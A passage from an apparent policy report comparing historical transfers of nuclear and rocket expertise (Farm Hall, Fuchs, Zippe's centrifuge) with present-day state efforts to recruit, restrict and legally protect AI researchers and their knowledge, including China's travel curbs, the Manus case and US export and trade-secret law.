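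The German project hadn't come close to building an atomic bomb. In June 1942 its researchers told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that they would need at least three to five years to build one with the resources they had, according to German History in Documents and Images. The ten scientists held at Farm Hall learned from the BBC that the United States had dropped one on Hiroshima. One of them, Horst Korsching, said the Americans were evidently capable of cooperation on a tremendous scale, while in Germany "each one said that the other was unimportant", according to the transcript published by Atomic Archive. Walther Gerlach, who had overseen the project for the government, shouted at Korsching not to contradict him.

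The Allies therefore learned how far a rival had progressed, but nothing that would have helped them build a bomb, because their own work was far ahead. Secret recording suited this purpose, since the physicists had less reason to exaggerate or conceal things among themselves than in an interrogation. It would have been a poor way to learn a technique, because people who share a skill seldom explain it to each other from the beginning.

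Heisenberg may have learned more at Farm Hall than his captors did. On the evening of the Hiroshima news, he told Hahn that a bomb might need about a tonne of the right kind of uranium. Eight days later, in a lecture to the other detainees, he gave a far smaller and much more accurate figure. His only new data came from press and radio reports, but he now knew that a bomb worked.

### How much time did Klaus Fuchs save?

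Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, joined Britain's atomic bomb project in 1941 and later worked at Los Alamos. According to MI5's *Klaus Fuchs*, he offered the project's secrets to Soviet intelligence late in 1941, after Germany invaded the Soviet Union, and later said he had believed the Soviets had a right to know about the bomb. He stayed in his job, so his employers still had the benefit of his work and didn't know for years that he had given away their secrets.

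The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. In November 1950 Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said Fuchs had sped up the Soviet work by one to two years, according to a newspaper report of the time, *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. Dean added that only about 150 people in the United States would know how to make the bomb, and that Fuchs knew all about it.

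Georgy Flerov, a physicist who had worked on the Soviet bomb, gave almost the same figure many years later, saying that spies such as Fuchs had saved "maybe one or two years at most", according to Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017). Flerov had a reason to give a low number, since he and his colleagues wanted credit for the bomb. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a recent estimate of six months to two years, while History Revealed's *Klaus Fuchs* gives two years as the conservative estimate.

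Historians and participants also disagree about how important Fuchs's contribution was. His biographer Frank Close thinks the information Fuchs passed on formed the basis of the Soviet bomb project, according to The Spectator's *How Klaus Fuchs's treachery may have averted Armageddon*. Some former Soviet intelligence officers made a similar claim in the 1990s, which so angered the Soviet scientists that they published the secret record of their own work, History Today reports. The scientists admitted that the intelligence had kept them from pursuing wrong approaches, but said they had still had to answer many questions themselves.

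Close's judgement could be right even if the spying saved only a year or two, because designing the bomb was only part of the work. Suppose a country needs three years to design a bomb and four to make the plutonium, and does both at once. A spy who delivers the complete design on the first day saves it no time unless he also helps with the plutonium.

Uranium, from which reactors make plutonium, was very scarce in the Soviet Union. In May 1945 the main atomic laboratory had only seven tons of uranium oxide, according to *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (Oleynikov, 2000). Soviet search teams then found about 300 tons of uranium compounds in Germany. The first Soviet research reactor needed 46 tons of uranium, and the first reactor for making plutonium needed 150. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, believed that the German uranium had saved a year, according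 to his colleague Yuli Khariton. If he was right, the uranium saved about as much time as the lower estimates for one of the most damaging spies in history.

The search teams found some of this uranium by force. Khariton and another physicist, Isaak Kikoin, traced a large shipment to a trading company and had one of its managers arrested. He refused to tell them where it was, so Kikoin handed him over to Soviet military counterintelligence. By the next morning the manager had named the town of Neustadt. Ten towns in the Soviet zone had that name, and the physicists found more than 100 tons in a leather factory in the tenth one they visited. The interrogation worked because the secret was a single fact that the captors could check, whereas they couldn't have extracted years of experience in bomb design from somebody overnight.

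### Rocket engineers on both sides

Germany's V-2 was the first long-range ballistic missile. Wernher von Braun, who led its development, chose to surrender to the Americans with many of his colleagues. The US Army also removed parts for about 100 missiles and tonnes of documents before Soviet forces took over the area. About 120 of the German engineers moved to Texas under the programme later known as Operation Paperclip. American officials overlooked von Braun's past as an SS officer and the use of concentration camp prisoners to build his missiles.

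Soviet recruiters had less success. They sent people into the American zone to offer rocket specialists high pay, food and the chance to stay in Germany, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Rest of the Rocket Scientists*. Helmut Gröttrup, a leading expert on the V-2's flight control system, was one of the few who accepted.

The Soviets soon forced Gröttrup to leave Germany. Early on 22 October 1946, in Operation Osoaviakhim, Soviet troops forced close to 7,000 people onto 92 trains, according to the editorial foreword to *Gorodomlya Island*, a memoir by Albring, one of the engineers. The passengers included more than 2,500 specialists in rockets, aircraft and other technologies, as well as family members.

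The Soviet government had planned to use the German rocket engineers while telling them very little. In August it had ordered the creation of a branch of its main rocket institute on Gorodomlya, an island in a lake north-west of Moscow. The branch would employ the Germans but isolate them from the institute's other work, according to RussianSpaceWeb. The first 73 specialists moved there with their families at the end of 1946, while others worked near Moscow.

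Soviet engineers first launched a V-2 on 18 October 1947, with German help, according to War on the Rocks. This was a year after the deportation and 18 months after the first American launch. The Soviets had German-made parts as well as German engineers, but one of the early rockets still strayed as much as 180 kilometres from its path. The Soviet programme continued to rely on the Germans, especially for guidance.

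That reliance faded once Soviet engineers could make the missile themselves. In the autumn of 1948, they flew a copy built in the Soviet Union. Gröttrup's group designed several more advanced missiles. The Soviet Union built none of them, but its engineers could study the plans for ideas. Nearly all the Germans on the island had gone home by the end of 1953. Four years later, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a rocket its own engineers had designed under Sergei Korolev.

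Soviet engineers thus got most of what the Germans already knew, but little of what they might have invented later. Isolation may be partly why. An engineer who can't see the latest test results will probably spend time on problems others have already solved, or design something nobody needs.

The United States eventually let von Braun run a large programme, but it also waited a long time for the benefit. The Army gave his group little important new work for several years, and their Redstone missile first flew in August 1953, almost eight years after the first of them had arrived. They went on to launch the first American satellite in 1958 and to lead the design of the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon. The United States could get this later work only by trusting the engineers with money, staff and secrets. This took so long that Korolev's Soviet team reached orbit first, without von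 Braun.

### How Gernot Zippe brought a centrifuge to the West

The clearest case of one person carrying valuable knowledge across a border involves the gas centrifuge, and it began with an American failure. Only the lighter uranium atoms, a small share of natural uranium, are suitable for a bomb, so a country must either make plutonium or separate those atoms out. A gas centrifuge separates them by spinning uranium gas very fast, which pushes the heavier atoms outward.

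The American bomb project gave each method of separation to one laboratory, usually under one famous scientist. *Zippe's Centrifuges* (Wellerstein, 2012) reports that the centrifuge went to Jesse Beams of the University of Virginia. In 1941 his method received nearly four times as much money as gaseous diffusion, which forces the gas through porous barriers. But Beams couldn't make his machines run well enough, and the project dropped the centrifuge in 1944. *Gas Centrifuge Theory and Development* (Kemp, 2009) describes the United States as giving up its early lead while the technology was still immature.

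In later work that Wellerstein summarises, Kemp argued that the centrifuge would have been practical during the war. Its mechanical problems could be solved with engineering ideas that were decades old, but Beams had not found the solutions. The United States had depended on one laboratory's judgement, and continued to believe for years that the method wasn't worth the effort. A spy who reported this in 1945 would have described American opinion accurately and steered his own government away from a good idea.

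Zippe, an Austrian with a scientific degree from Vienna, worked on radar and aircraft research during the war before Soviet forces captured him. Oleynikov writes that Soviet officials moved him in the summer of 1946 from a prison camp near Moscow to an institute at Sukhumi, on the Black Sea. He took charge of the centrifuge experiments in a group under Max Steenbeck, a former Siemens director who had got out of a camp by writing to the secret police about his scientific background. The group grew to between 60 and 100 Germans and Russians.

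By the early 1950s they had solved the problems that Beams could not. A few clever changes made their machine spin reliably without special materials.

American intelligence knew about the centrifuge work but didn't realise how much it mattered. The CIA had a report on the centrifuge by June 1955. Its *Contributions of German Scientists to the Soviet Atomic Energy Program* (1957), which drew on interviews with scientists who had returned, ranked German work on uranium production first in importance and a new barrier for gaseous diffusion second. It credited Steenbeck's group with little more than investigating one possible method, and described his difficulty in explaining many failures to Soviet officials. The CIA's analysts may have paid more attention to gaseous diffusion because the Soviet Union was then relying on it.

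Zippe left the Soviet Union in 1956. According to Wellerstein, he and his colleagues had persuaded the Soviets to release him early by offering to help commercialise centrifuges in Europe. He went first to East Germany and then to the West, where he showed researchers how to build the centrifuge. In 1958 and 1959 he rebuilt it from memory in Beams's department at the University of Virginia, and wrote reports with diagrams that were apparently never secret.

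In 1960 the US government saw that the centrifuge could help other countries get nuclear weapons, and it tried to make the technology secret again. This restricted researchers in the United States but not those in Europe, who already had the design. By Kemp's count, at least 20 countries have since built or acquired centrifuges.

Zippe was unusually well placed to pass on what he knew. He had run the experiments himself, whereas Collins heard of laser builders who failed to learn from a man who had the details but had never built the laser. The crucial improvements were few enough for one person to remember. Zippe also wanted the machine to spread, and the people he worked with had struggled with the same problems, so they could see at once why his solutions mattered. Even so, he brought a team's results without the team's ability to discover them. Dozens of people had taken years to find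 what he could reproduce in less than two years.

### Killing scientists to stop a programme

A state can also kill a rival's scientists so that nobody can use their knowledge. Almost 20 Iranian nuclear scientists died in the June 2025 war with Israel, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War*, and the Israeli military named 11 it had killed. The institute thinks very few people in such a secretive programme would have known how all the parts fitted together, according to Washington Free Beacon's *'This Time the Israeli Effort Is Different'*. RUSI's *Can Iran still build nuclear weapons after the US bombing?* (2025) disagrees, arguing that Iran has decades of expertise which assassinations won't destroy. Israeli military intelligence claimed a setback of years, according to JNS's *Israel Believes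 Iranian Nuclear Program Was Set Back By Years*. The US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated "maybe a few months", though senior American officials rejected this, according to Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program*. Neither figure shows what the killings achieved, because the Israeli one covers the whole campaign, including attacks on factories and archives, and the American one covers the bombing of three nuclear sites. Researchers at Georgia Tech collected nearly 100 cases of states targeting scientists since 1944 and concluded that doing so may delay a nuclear programme but is unlikely to end it, and could make the targeted country want nuclear weapons more.

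### What a captor needs besides the scientist

Even a state that completely controls captive scientists needs some cooperation to get good work from them. In 1945 Lavrenty Beria, head of the Soviet secret police, told the physicist Manfred von Ardenne to build an atomic bomb. Von Ardenne feared that he would never see Germany again if he did. He suggested that his institute work on separating uranium while Soviet scientists built the bomb. The officials could have forced him to work on the bomb, but they agreed to his proposal after half an hour's discussion.

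Openly refusing to work was dangerous. In 1948 two German scientists at another laboratory went on strike, perhaps because their two-year contracts had run out and they still couldn't go home. The authorities imprisoned both and sentenced one, Karl-Heinrich Riewe, to 25 years in labour camps. The sentence may have frightened the others into continuing to work, but the Soviet Union got no more research from Riewe. It had more to gain from rewards, and gave several of the Germans Stalin Prizes.

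The scientists' new colleagues must also want them to succeed. The CIA describes a German group in Leningrad that was getting poor results with a large magnet. A Soviet specialist, Vekshinskiy, knew the magnet was badly set up but didn't tell the Germans. He tried one of their devices with his own correctly adjusted magnet and got much better results. When officials berated the Germans for failing, the Soviet physicist Lev Artsimovich revealed what had happened. The group also had to pass its data to a Soviet laboratory but couldn't see the laboratory's results or use the libraries in Leningrad, so it repeated work others had already done.

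Nikolaus Riehl, an expert on producing uranium metal, had better conditions. Two Soviet physicists collected him in May 1945 for "a few days" of talks, and he stayed for ten years. He had much of the equipment from his old company, which Soviet troops had taken to the new factory at Elektrostal, near Moscow. When Avraamy Zavenyagin, the official in charge, asked the workers there where each machine had come from, every answer was Germany.

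Riehl's group still needed outside information. They read about a much better way to purify uranium in a Russian translation of the US government's published history of the bomb project, and had the method ready by June 1946. A Soviet scientist suggested another important improvement. Riehl had given the Soviet Union a quick start, but by 1950 production was running smoothly without much help from the Germans, and he asked to leave.

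A captor may also lose secrets when it lets people go. The CIA learned a good deal about the Soviet nuclear programme by interviewing Germans who came home in the 1950s, according to History News Network's *CIA Debriefed Soviet H-Bomb Eye-Witness in 1957*. The Soviets had tried to limit this by giving many of them less sensitive work for several years before releasing them. But Zippe's knowledge was still valuable when he left, because the rest of the world hadn't caught up.

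### Where the comparison with AI fails

An AI developer can use some kinds of knowledge much faster than a bomb programme could. The Soviet Union had to find uranium and build reactors before it could use what Fuchs had told it about the bomb. A rival lab that already has chips and experienced engineers could begin testing a short algorithmic secret the day it learned it.

An algorithmic secret can also make up for a shortage of chips. A method that cuts the computing needed for a training run by a third lets a developer do the same work with a third fewer chips, whereas Fuchs's description of the bomb didn't give the Soviet Union any more uranium. A country that can't buy enough chips may therefore gain more from such a secret than the history of the bomb suggests.

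AI knowledge also goes out of date sooner. The V-2 was still worth copying three years after the war, and Zippe's design was valuable for decades. After a year in captivity, an AI researcher might know only last year's methods and a roadmap her lab had abandoned. Her research taste would last longer, but her captors would have to put her to work to benefit from it, and they would have trouble telling whether she was helping. A government could test a captured engineer's rocket by launching it, but if an AI researcher recommended a promising experiment that failed, her captors wouldn't know whether she had made a mistake or misled them deliberately.

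The circumstances of 1945 were also unusual. Germany was defeated and occupied, and many of its scientists were short of food and work. Oleynikov describes work for the Soviets as a "flight from hunger" for the poorer ones. Frontier AI researchers are among the best-paid employees in the world, and their employers would quickly notice if one disappeared. No state is publicly known to have abducted one to learn a lab's methods. A state that wanted those methods could more easily hire someone who, like Zippe, was willing to share what he knew, or find someone who, like Fuchs, would stay in his job and keep reporting.

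## How do governments now compete for AI researchers' knowledge, and guard it?

Governments try to gain AI knowledge mainly by recruiting people who have it, and they try to keep it by limiting what those people may do. China restricts travel, and some of its leading AI researchers reportedly need permission to go abroad. The United States regulates what people may tell foreigners and which foreign projects its citizens may help.

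### From travel advice to exit bans

In February 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. According to *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025), the authorities feared that Chinese experts might reveal confidential information about the country's progress, or that a foreign government might detain an executive as a bargaining chip. Canada had arrested Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, in 2018 at the request of the United States.

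People could still travel if they had to, but they were supposed to report their plans beforehand and tell the authorities afterwards what they had done and whom they had met. The government could therefore also learn from these trips, for example by asking a researcher what she had talked about over dinner with somebody from an American lab.

By May 2026, certain founders, researchers and executives at private Chinese firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed approval to travel, according to *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times. China had long restricted nuclear scientists, prominent academics and executives of state companies, but rarely employees of private ones. Officials reportedly chose people for their importance to the country, regardless of rank or employer. This makes sense if the aim is to protect knowledge,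 since a young engineer who designed a training method may know more about it than her company's vice-presidents.

*China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (Bloomberg, in The Business Times, 2026) reports that the government extended the requirement to some families later in the year. The spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now need approval even for short trips. Officials had already notified several people, but Bloomberg's sources didn't know whether the rule applied to the families of everyone on the list.

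All of these reports rely on unnamed sources, and neither the industry ministry nor the companies answered Bloomberg's questions about the approval requirement. Two news organisations, each with its own sources, described increasingly strict controls, so some restrictions probably exist. Nobody outside the government knows how many people the restrictions cover or how often officials refuse permission.

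On 31 July 2026 China's cabinet, the State Council, issued a regulation on entering and leaving the country, which took effect on 15 September. Most of its 19 articles deal with matters such as travel warnings, false documents and visa agencies. Article 4 lets the commerce ministry and other national authorities stop a citizen from leaving if he or she has broken rules on export control, technology trade or similar matters in a way that "may endanger national industrial security or technological security". The English is from Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), and the official Chinese text is Xinhua's *国务院关于出境入境管理的规定* (2026).

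The same article sets exit bans of six months to three years for people who obtained travel documents by fraud or who harmed national security while abroad. It gives no time limit for the technology ban. Under Article 6, officials must normally tell the person in writing why they have imposed a ban and how to challenge it. But they may say nothing if an explanation could affect national security or a criminal investigation, so a researcher might not learn of the ban until reaching the airport.

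China's immigration administration told the state newspaper Global Times that the regulation would not affect ordinary tourism, study or business. An unnamed police university professor said that a ban requires both a violation and a possible danger to security, according to Global Times' *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities* (2026). The newspaper also noted that the US State Department can refuse a passport to someone whose activities abroad are likely to cause serious damage to national security.

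Lawyers read the text largely the same way. Mondaq's *In-Depth Analysis Of State Council Order No. 841* (2026) concludes that officials can't ban someone from leaving solely because of her occupation or employer, and that the regulation creates no general system of exit approval. But National Law Review's *China Links Export Controls to Exit Bans* notes that the government had issued no guidance on how it would apply the rule. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told AFP that only actual cases would show outsiders how broadly China interprets it, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

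If the lawyers are right, the regulation doesn't authorise the approval requirement that Bloomberg described. Article 4 doesn't cover a researcher who has broken no rule, but she may still need permission to attend a conference. Bloomberg treats the two systems as separate and cites no published rule for the approvals.

| Measure | Date | Who it affects | How the public knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to avoid the United States | Reported February 2025 | Leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers | Unnamed sources |
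| Approval before foreign travel | Reported May 2026 | Selected founders, researchers and executives at private firms | Unnamed sources |
| Exit ban for breaking technology rules | In force 15 September 2026 | Citizens whose violation may endanger industrial or technological security | Published regulation |
| Approval for relatives' travel | Reported after the exit rules took effect | Spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives | Unnamed sources |

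### When an engineer's trip counts as an export

What Article 4 covers depends on what China's technology trade rules prohibit, and the government expanded those rules in 2026. A regulation on foreign investment, in force since 1 July, applies export restrictions to technology that leaves the country with people. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *中国对外投资规则迎来新变化* (2026) that sending technical staff abroad or providing cross-border training can count as exporting technology, as can selling or licensing intellectual property. A company that moved its engineers to Singapore might therefore need a licence for what they know, even if they took no files.

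That applies only if the technology is on China's control list. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list, involving large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing, according to Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026). The ministries would, for example, ban the export of AI methods for generating malicious code and restrict the export of methods for finding software vulnerabilities. Companies must register exports of the listed technologies while the ministries consider comments.

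The proposal exempts technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases, and promises automatic licences for new open-source releases and for joint research that uses foreign resources. The commerce ministry's spokesperson said most AI technology could still leave China freely.

An engineer could thus explain a published method to anybody. She would find it harder to tell whether she could mention a small, unpublished improvement that her team made last month. If she discussed it abroad and officials considered it part of a restricted technology, the conversation might be a violation. If they found out about it, they might impose an exit ban when she came home.

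### Why Beijing made Meta give up Manus

The best-known exit ban involving AI came before the new regulation. Manus, an AI agent that does tasks such as web research, began as a Chinese product and became famous in March 2025. Later that year, the company behind it moved its headquarters and main engineers to Singapore and stopped operating in China. On 29 December, Meta announced that it was buying the company. Reuters reported a price of about $2 billion.

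In March 2026 China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, summoned Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and its chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible violations of investment rules and then told them they couldn't leave China, the Financial Times reported, citing three people. Both men lived in Singapore, according to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026), so the government could keep them in China only because they had travelled there.

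On 27 April the commission announced that the authorities had prohibited the purchase and ordered the companies to undo it. Meta had already begun combining Manus with its own business, and Manus employees had moved into Meta's Singapore offices. At the start of June Meta cut them off from its internal data and stopped its own staff from using Manus for internal projects, according to The Next Web's *Meta has cut Manus off from its internal systems* (2026).

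Manus resumed independent operations under its founders on 1 September, according to Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*. The founders and earlier investors bought the company back, and in October its parent company announced raising more than $500 million from investors led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, according to Exame's *Sob pressão de Pequim, IA Manus se separa da Meta* (2026).

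In August the Financial Times reported that Beijing planned to lift the founders' travel ban and that Xiao had told employees he would soon return to Singapore, according to RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA*. Neither the company nor the government has publicly confirmed that the ban has ended.

China got the company back, but it couldn't make Meta's engineers forget what they had learned in the five months before Meta cut off access. It did prevent Meta from using the founders' future work, which may have been the main thing Meta was paying for. The loss to a frontier lab could have been greater, because Manus built its agent largely on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude, so its founders knew more about making an agent useful than about training a leading model.

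The officials stopped the founders from leaving six months before the exit regulation took effect, and reportedly asked about investment rules. So China could already keep technical founders in the country, and publishing the new rule may have served partly as a warning to others. Dylan Loh of Nanyang Technological University told AFP that the restrictions "send a message" that China will act against leaks.

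### What Americans may tell and whom they may help

American rules can treat a conversation inside the United States as an export. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the country is a "deemed export" under the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. The release counts as an export to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident.

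If a company would need a licence to send an explanation of a controlled chipmaking process to China, it also needs one for an engineer in California to give that explanation to a Chinese colleague there. It doesn't need one if the colleague has a green card, because the rule doesn't count permanent residents of the United States as foreign persons. Published information and most university research intended for publication are also exempt.

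The rule matters much more for chips than for AI models. In 2025, the control list included many technologies for designing and making chips, but nothing that would cover most of a language model's training recipe. In January 2025, a separate Biden administration rule added the weights of the most advanced closed models, but not training methods. The Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind that rule, just before companies had to comply.

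Enforcing the deemed-export rule strictly would also hurt American companies, which employ many foreign engineers. When the Commerce Department tightened its limits on advanced computing chips in October 2023, it excluded deemed exports from the new licence requirements. If a rule covered training methods, frontier labs could have to get a licence for each of their many Chinese researchers or move them to a separate project.

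A different American rule restricts a person's work even if she knows no secrets. Since October 2022, "US persons", including citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, have needed a licence to support the production of advanced chips at factories in China. The rule covers logic chips made with a 14- or 16-nanometre process or better, as well as advanced memory chips. An American engineer in Shanghai could break it by servicing a machine that contained no American technology.

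Equipment makers reacted within days. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, told its American employees to stop serving customers in China while it assessed the rule. Several American suppliers withdrew staff from Chinese factories. The United States could thus quickly deprive those factories of expert help, but their Chinese engineers kept what they had already learned.

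The rule depends on citizenship, which people can change. Gerald Yin, who worked in Silicon Valley before he founded the Chinese equipment maker AMEC, had been a US citizen, but the company's annual report for 2024 listed him as Chinese. A threat to prosecute Americans may therefore push someone with strong ties to China to side with China permanently.

The United States has no comparable general ban on working for a Chinese AI lab. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that US persons might need a licence to help train a model if they knew it was for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence in China. An engineer who improves a Chinese company's chatbot would usually have no such knowledge, even if the army later used the same methods.

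American immigration policy has made it harder to hire people from abroad. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new petitions for H-1B visas, which companies use to hire skilled foreign workers. The fee applies when the worker is outside the country. It is minor for a lab that pays a researcher $10 million a year, but serious for a startup or when the recruit is junior. The following month China introduced its K visa for young science and technology graduates, who don't need an employer to sponsor them.

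### How China recruited former ASML engineers

In December 2025, Reuters published the most detailed account of recent state-backed recruitment. It reported that China had assembled a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, and that the team had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine. These machines use light to print the tiny circuits of advanced chips, including the ones that train AI models. ASML is the only company that sells them, and the United States had tried harder to keep them out of China than any other machine.

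The recruits included recently retired engineers born in China, who had valuable knowledge but fewer obligations to an employer. One was surprised to receive an identity card in a false name along with his generous signing bonus. He found former colleagues there who were also using aliases. Chinese programmes to recruit experts in such fields had offered signing bonuses of 3 million to 5 million yuan (about $420,000 to $700,000) and help buying a home.

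According to Reuters, the team finished the prototype in early 2025. It could generate extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took almost two decades to go from its first prototype to commercial chip production, so even finishing in 2030 would be much faster.

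The team also moved quickly because it took parts from older ASML machines, bought others through intermediaries, and had about 100 recent graduates working on taking components apart and putting them back together. China still had trouble matching the mirrors that the German company Zeiss makes for ASML. The account depends on unnamed sources, and a prototype that makes light could be many years from a machine ready for daily factory use. If the report is accurate, though, the former employees gave China a good start on a technology it couldn't buy.

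Recruiting a frontier AI researcher would be simpler in some ways, because an AI lab doesn't need unique mirrors to test a training method. Nobody has publicly documented a secret state project staffed by former OpenAI or Anthropic researchers, but Chinese companies have recruited openly. Wu Yonghui left Google in 2025 to lead AI model research at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and Tencent hired the former OpenAI researcher Yao Shunyu. These were ordinary job moves, and neither shows that a recruit passed on secrets.

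### Has anyone forced an AI researcher to reveal secrets?

There is no publicly documented case of a government or company coercing an AI researcher to reveal a lab's methods. The detention of the Manus founders comes closest, but they were reportedly questioned about a business deal, and the ban was apparently meant to keep knowledge in China. The debriefings after foreign trips involve some pressure to talk, but there are no reports of anyone using them to extract another lab's secrets.

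This is weak evidence that coercion hasn't happened. A researcher who gave in to threats against relatives would have good reasons to keep quiet, and her employer might never find out. Prosecutors also have more evidence when someone copies files, as in the case of the former Google engineer Linwei Ding, than when someone answers questions on a visit home.

Governments do pressure people through their relatives for other purposes. In 2023 a jury in New York convicted three men over a Chinese campaign to make a fugitive former official living in New Jersey return to China. The campaign's organisers had flown his elderly father to the United States to persuade him. A government could use similar methods on a researcher, but so far that remains a fear.

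States can also use invitations, which are easier than threats. In 2017 a Chinese intelligence officer, Xu Yanjun, arranged for an engineer at GE Aviation to give a talk at a university in Nanjing and paid for the trip. He later asked the engineer for technical information about jet engines, but by then the engineer was cooperating with the FBI. An American court sentenced Xu to 20 years in prison in 2022. An invitation costs little and doesn't alarm the target, whereas a threat may prompt her to go to her employer's security team.

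### Do exit controls make researchers leave sooner?

China's travel controls could encourage people to leave before the controls apply to them. A student with an offer from a foreign university can still go, but if she becomes a leading engineer at DeepSeek, she may need permission for a holiday abroad. Bloomberg's first report raised the possibility of early departures and noted that Chinese labs might also find it harder to recruit and keep staff.

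A student who leaves China with her talent and university education takes less knowledge out of the country than a senior engineer who also knows a lab's latest methods and plans. So even if the controls protect secrets, China could still lose some of its best future researchers.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 senior researchers would leave China each year without controls. The controls keep 40 of them at home, but 80 more students go abroad and stay there. If one in four of these students would have become a senior researcher in China, the country loses 20 future experts to keep 40 current ones, and if three in four would have, it loses 60. China would also keep the current researchers immediately but lose the future ones years later, which could make the policy look better than it is.

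Researchers who already live abroad face a similar choice. Few have returned to China, but one who did, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot AI. If someone like him now expects to lose the freedom to leave again, he may not return. The Manus founders' experience could discourage even short visits.

China depends less on returning researchers than it used to, as DeepSeek's success with a team trained in China showed. Most of its engineers have family, friends and good careers at home, so many may accept some travel restrictions. American visa policy also makes it harder for the others to leave.

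It will take several years to see whether the approval requirement reported by Bloomberg leads more Chinese graduates to choose foreign employers. Sheehan and Zhuang's figures on Chinese researchers in the United States end before that report. Because AI methods go out of date quickly, China could probably protect most secrets by making researchers wait a year after leaving a sensitive project before they moved abroad. A promise to let them go after that year would give students less reason to leave early, but neither the published technology ban nor the reported approval system includes one.

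## What can the law stop a departing researcher from using?

American and British researchers can leave their country freely, and most can join a competitor as soon as they like. Their old lab's main legal protection is trade-secret law, which limits what they may use in the new job.

In the United States, the main civil law is the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which lets owners of trade secrets sue in federal court. To win, a lab must show that the information was a trade secret, meaning that the lab took reasonable measures to keep it secret and that it was valuable because competitors didn't know it and couldn't easily find it out by proper means. The lab must also show that the defendant acquired, disclosed or used the secret improperly, for example by stealing it or by persuading someone to break a duty of secrecy. The Act doesn't stop a competitor from using a method it discovered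 independently.

Suppose a lab finds an unpublished change to its training procedure that cuts the computing required by a third, and lets only 40 engineers see it. The change would probably qualify as a trade secret. It would lose that status once the lab described it at a conference, however much the research had cost.

### Skill belongs to the employee

Courts don't let an employer claim the general knowledge, skill and experience that people acquire in their work. The leading English case is *Faccenda Chicken v Fowler* (1986), in which a sales manager left a poultry company and started selling chickens from refrigerated vans in the same area. He knew his old employer's customers, routes and prices, and the Court of Appeal held that he could use this information. The judges reasoned that employees must keep much of this information confidential while employed, but that afterwards they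 must protect only trade secrets or information just as sensitive.

Most tacit knowledge therefore goes with the researcher. An engineer who can sense that a training run is going wrong is using skill, even if she learned it entirely at her old lab's expense. The litigator Sarah Tishler notes in Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* that a growing number of American courts also require a company to identify its secret with "sufficient particularity". A lab can't do that for know-how that nobody has put into words.

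Remembering a secret instead of copying it is no defence. In *Ed Nowogroski Insurance v. Rucker* (1999), the Supreme Court of Washington State held that insurance salesmen could be liable for using a confidential customer list, whether they had taken it on paper or memorised it. An AI researcher who memorises an unpublished setting and types it into a rival's code could be liable for the same reason.

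Failed experiments are harder to classify. American courts have sometimes treated their results as trade secrets. But if a researcher knows that a certain data filter makes large models worse, a court can hardly order her to recommend it at her new lab. She could obey the law by saying nothing while her colleagues tried the filter, but she might still reveal her doubts unintentionally.

### Non-competes and paid leave

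A non-compete clause avoids these difficulties. The researcher promises not to work for a competitor for a set period after leaving, so the old employer only has to show where the researcher now works.

California has refused to enforce nearly all noncompete clauses since 1872, with exceptions for cases such as the sale of a business. A state law that took effect in 2024 extends this to clauses signed outside California. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered in the state, so most leading American labs can't use noncompetes to stop their researchers from joining a rival lab.

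Most other states enforce a non-compete if its length and scope are reasonable. Florida went further in 2025 by allowing restrictions of up to four years for some highly paid employees. The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban nearly all non-competes in 2024, but a federal judge in Texas set the rule aside before it took effect, and the commission dropped its appeal in September 2025. There is no general federal ban, though the commission can still challenge individual companies' clauses.

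British courts will enforce a non-compete that protects a legitimate interest, such as trade secrets, and goes no further than necessary. The government proposed a three-month limit in 2023 but didn't pass it. In November 2025 a new government asked for views on several options, including a limit and a complete ban. Neither was law when that consultation closed in February 2026.

London-based Google DeepMind has reportedly used this freedom. Business Insider reported in April 2025, citing former employees, that some of its British staff had paid non-competes of six months, and some senior researchers a year. Google said it used non-competes selectively. British employers often achieve the same thing with "garden leave", in which someone who has resigned stays on the payroll but doesn't work.

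A year of paid leave protects a roadmap well, because most of it will be out of date when the researcher starts her new job. But she will still have nearly all her research taste. Her old lab also pays her a year's salary for no work, and she may struggle to catch up with a field that changes so quickly. The wait doesn't keep people from leaving either, since most of the researchers and engineers in Zeki's count of DeepMind's departures joined a direct competitor.

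### Can a court assume that she will give the secrets away?

Some American courts have stopped people from taking a new job even though they hadn't signed a non-compete. Under the doctrine of "inevitable disclosure", the former employer argues that the new job is so similar to the old one that the person couldn't do it without using the former employer's secrets.

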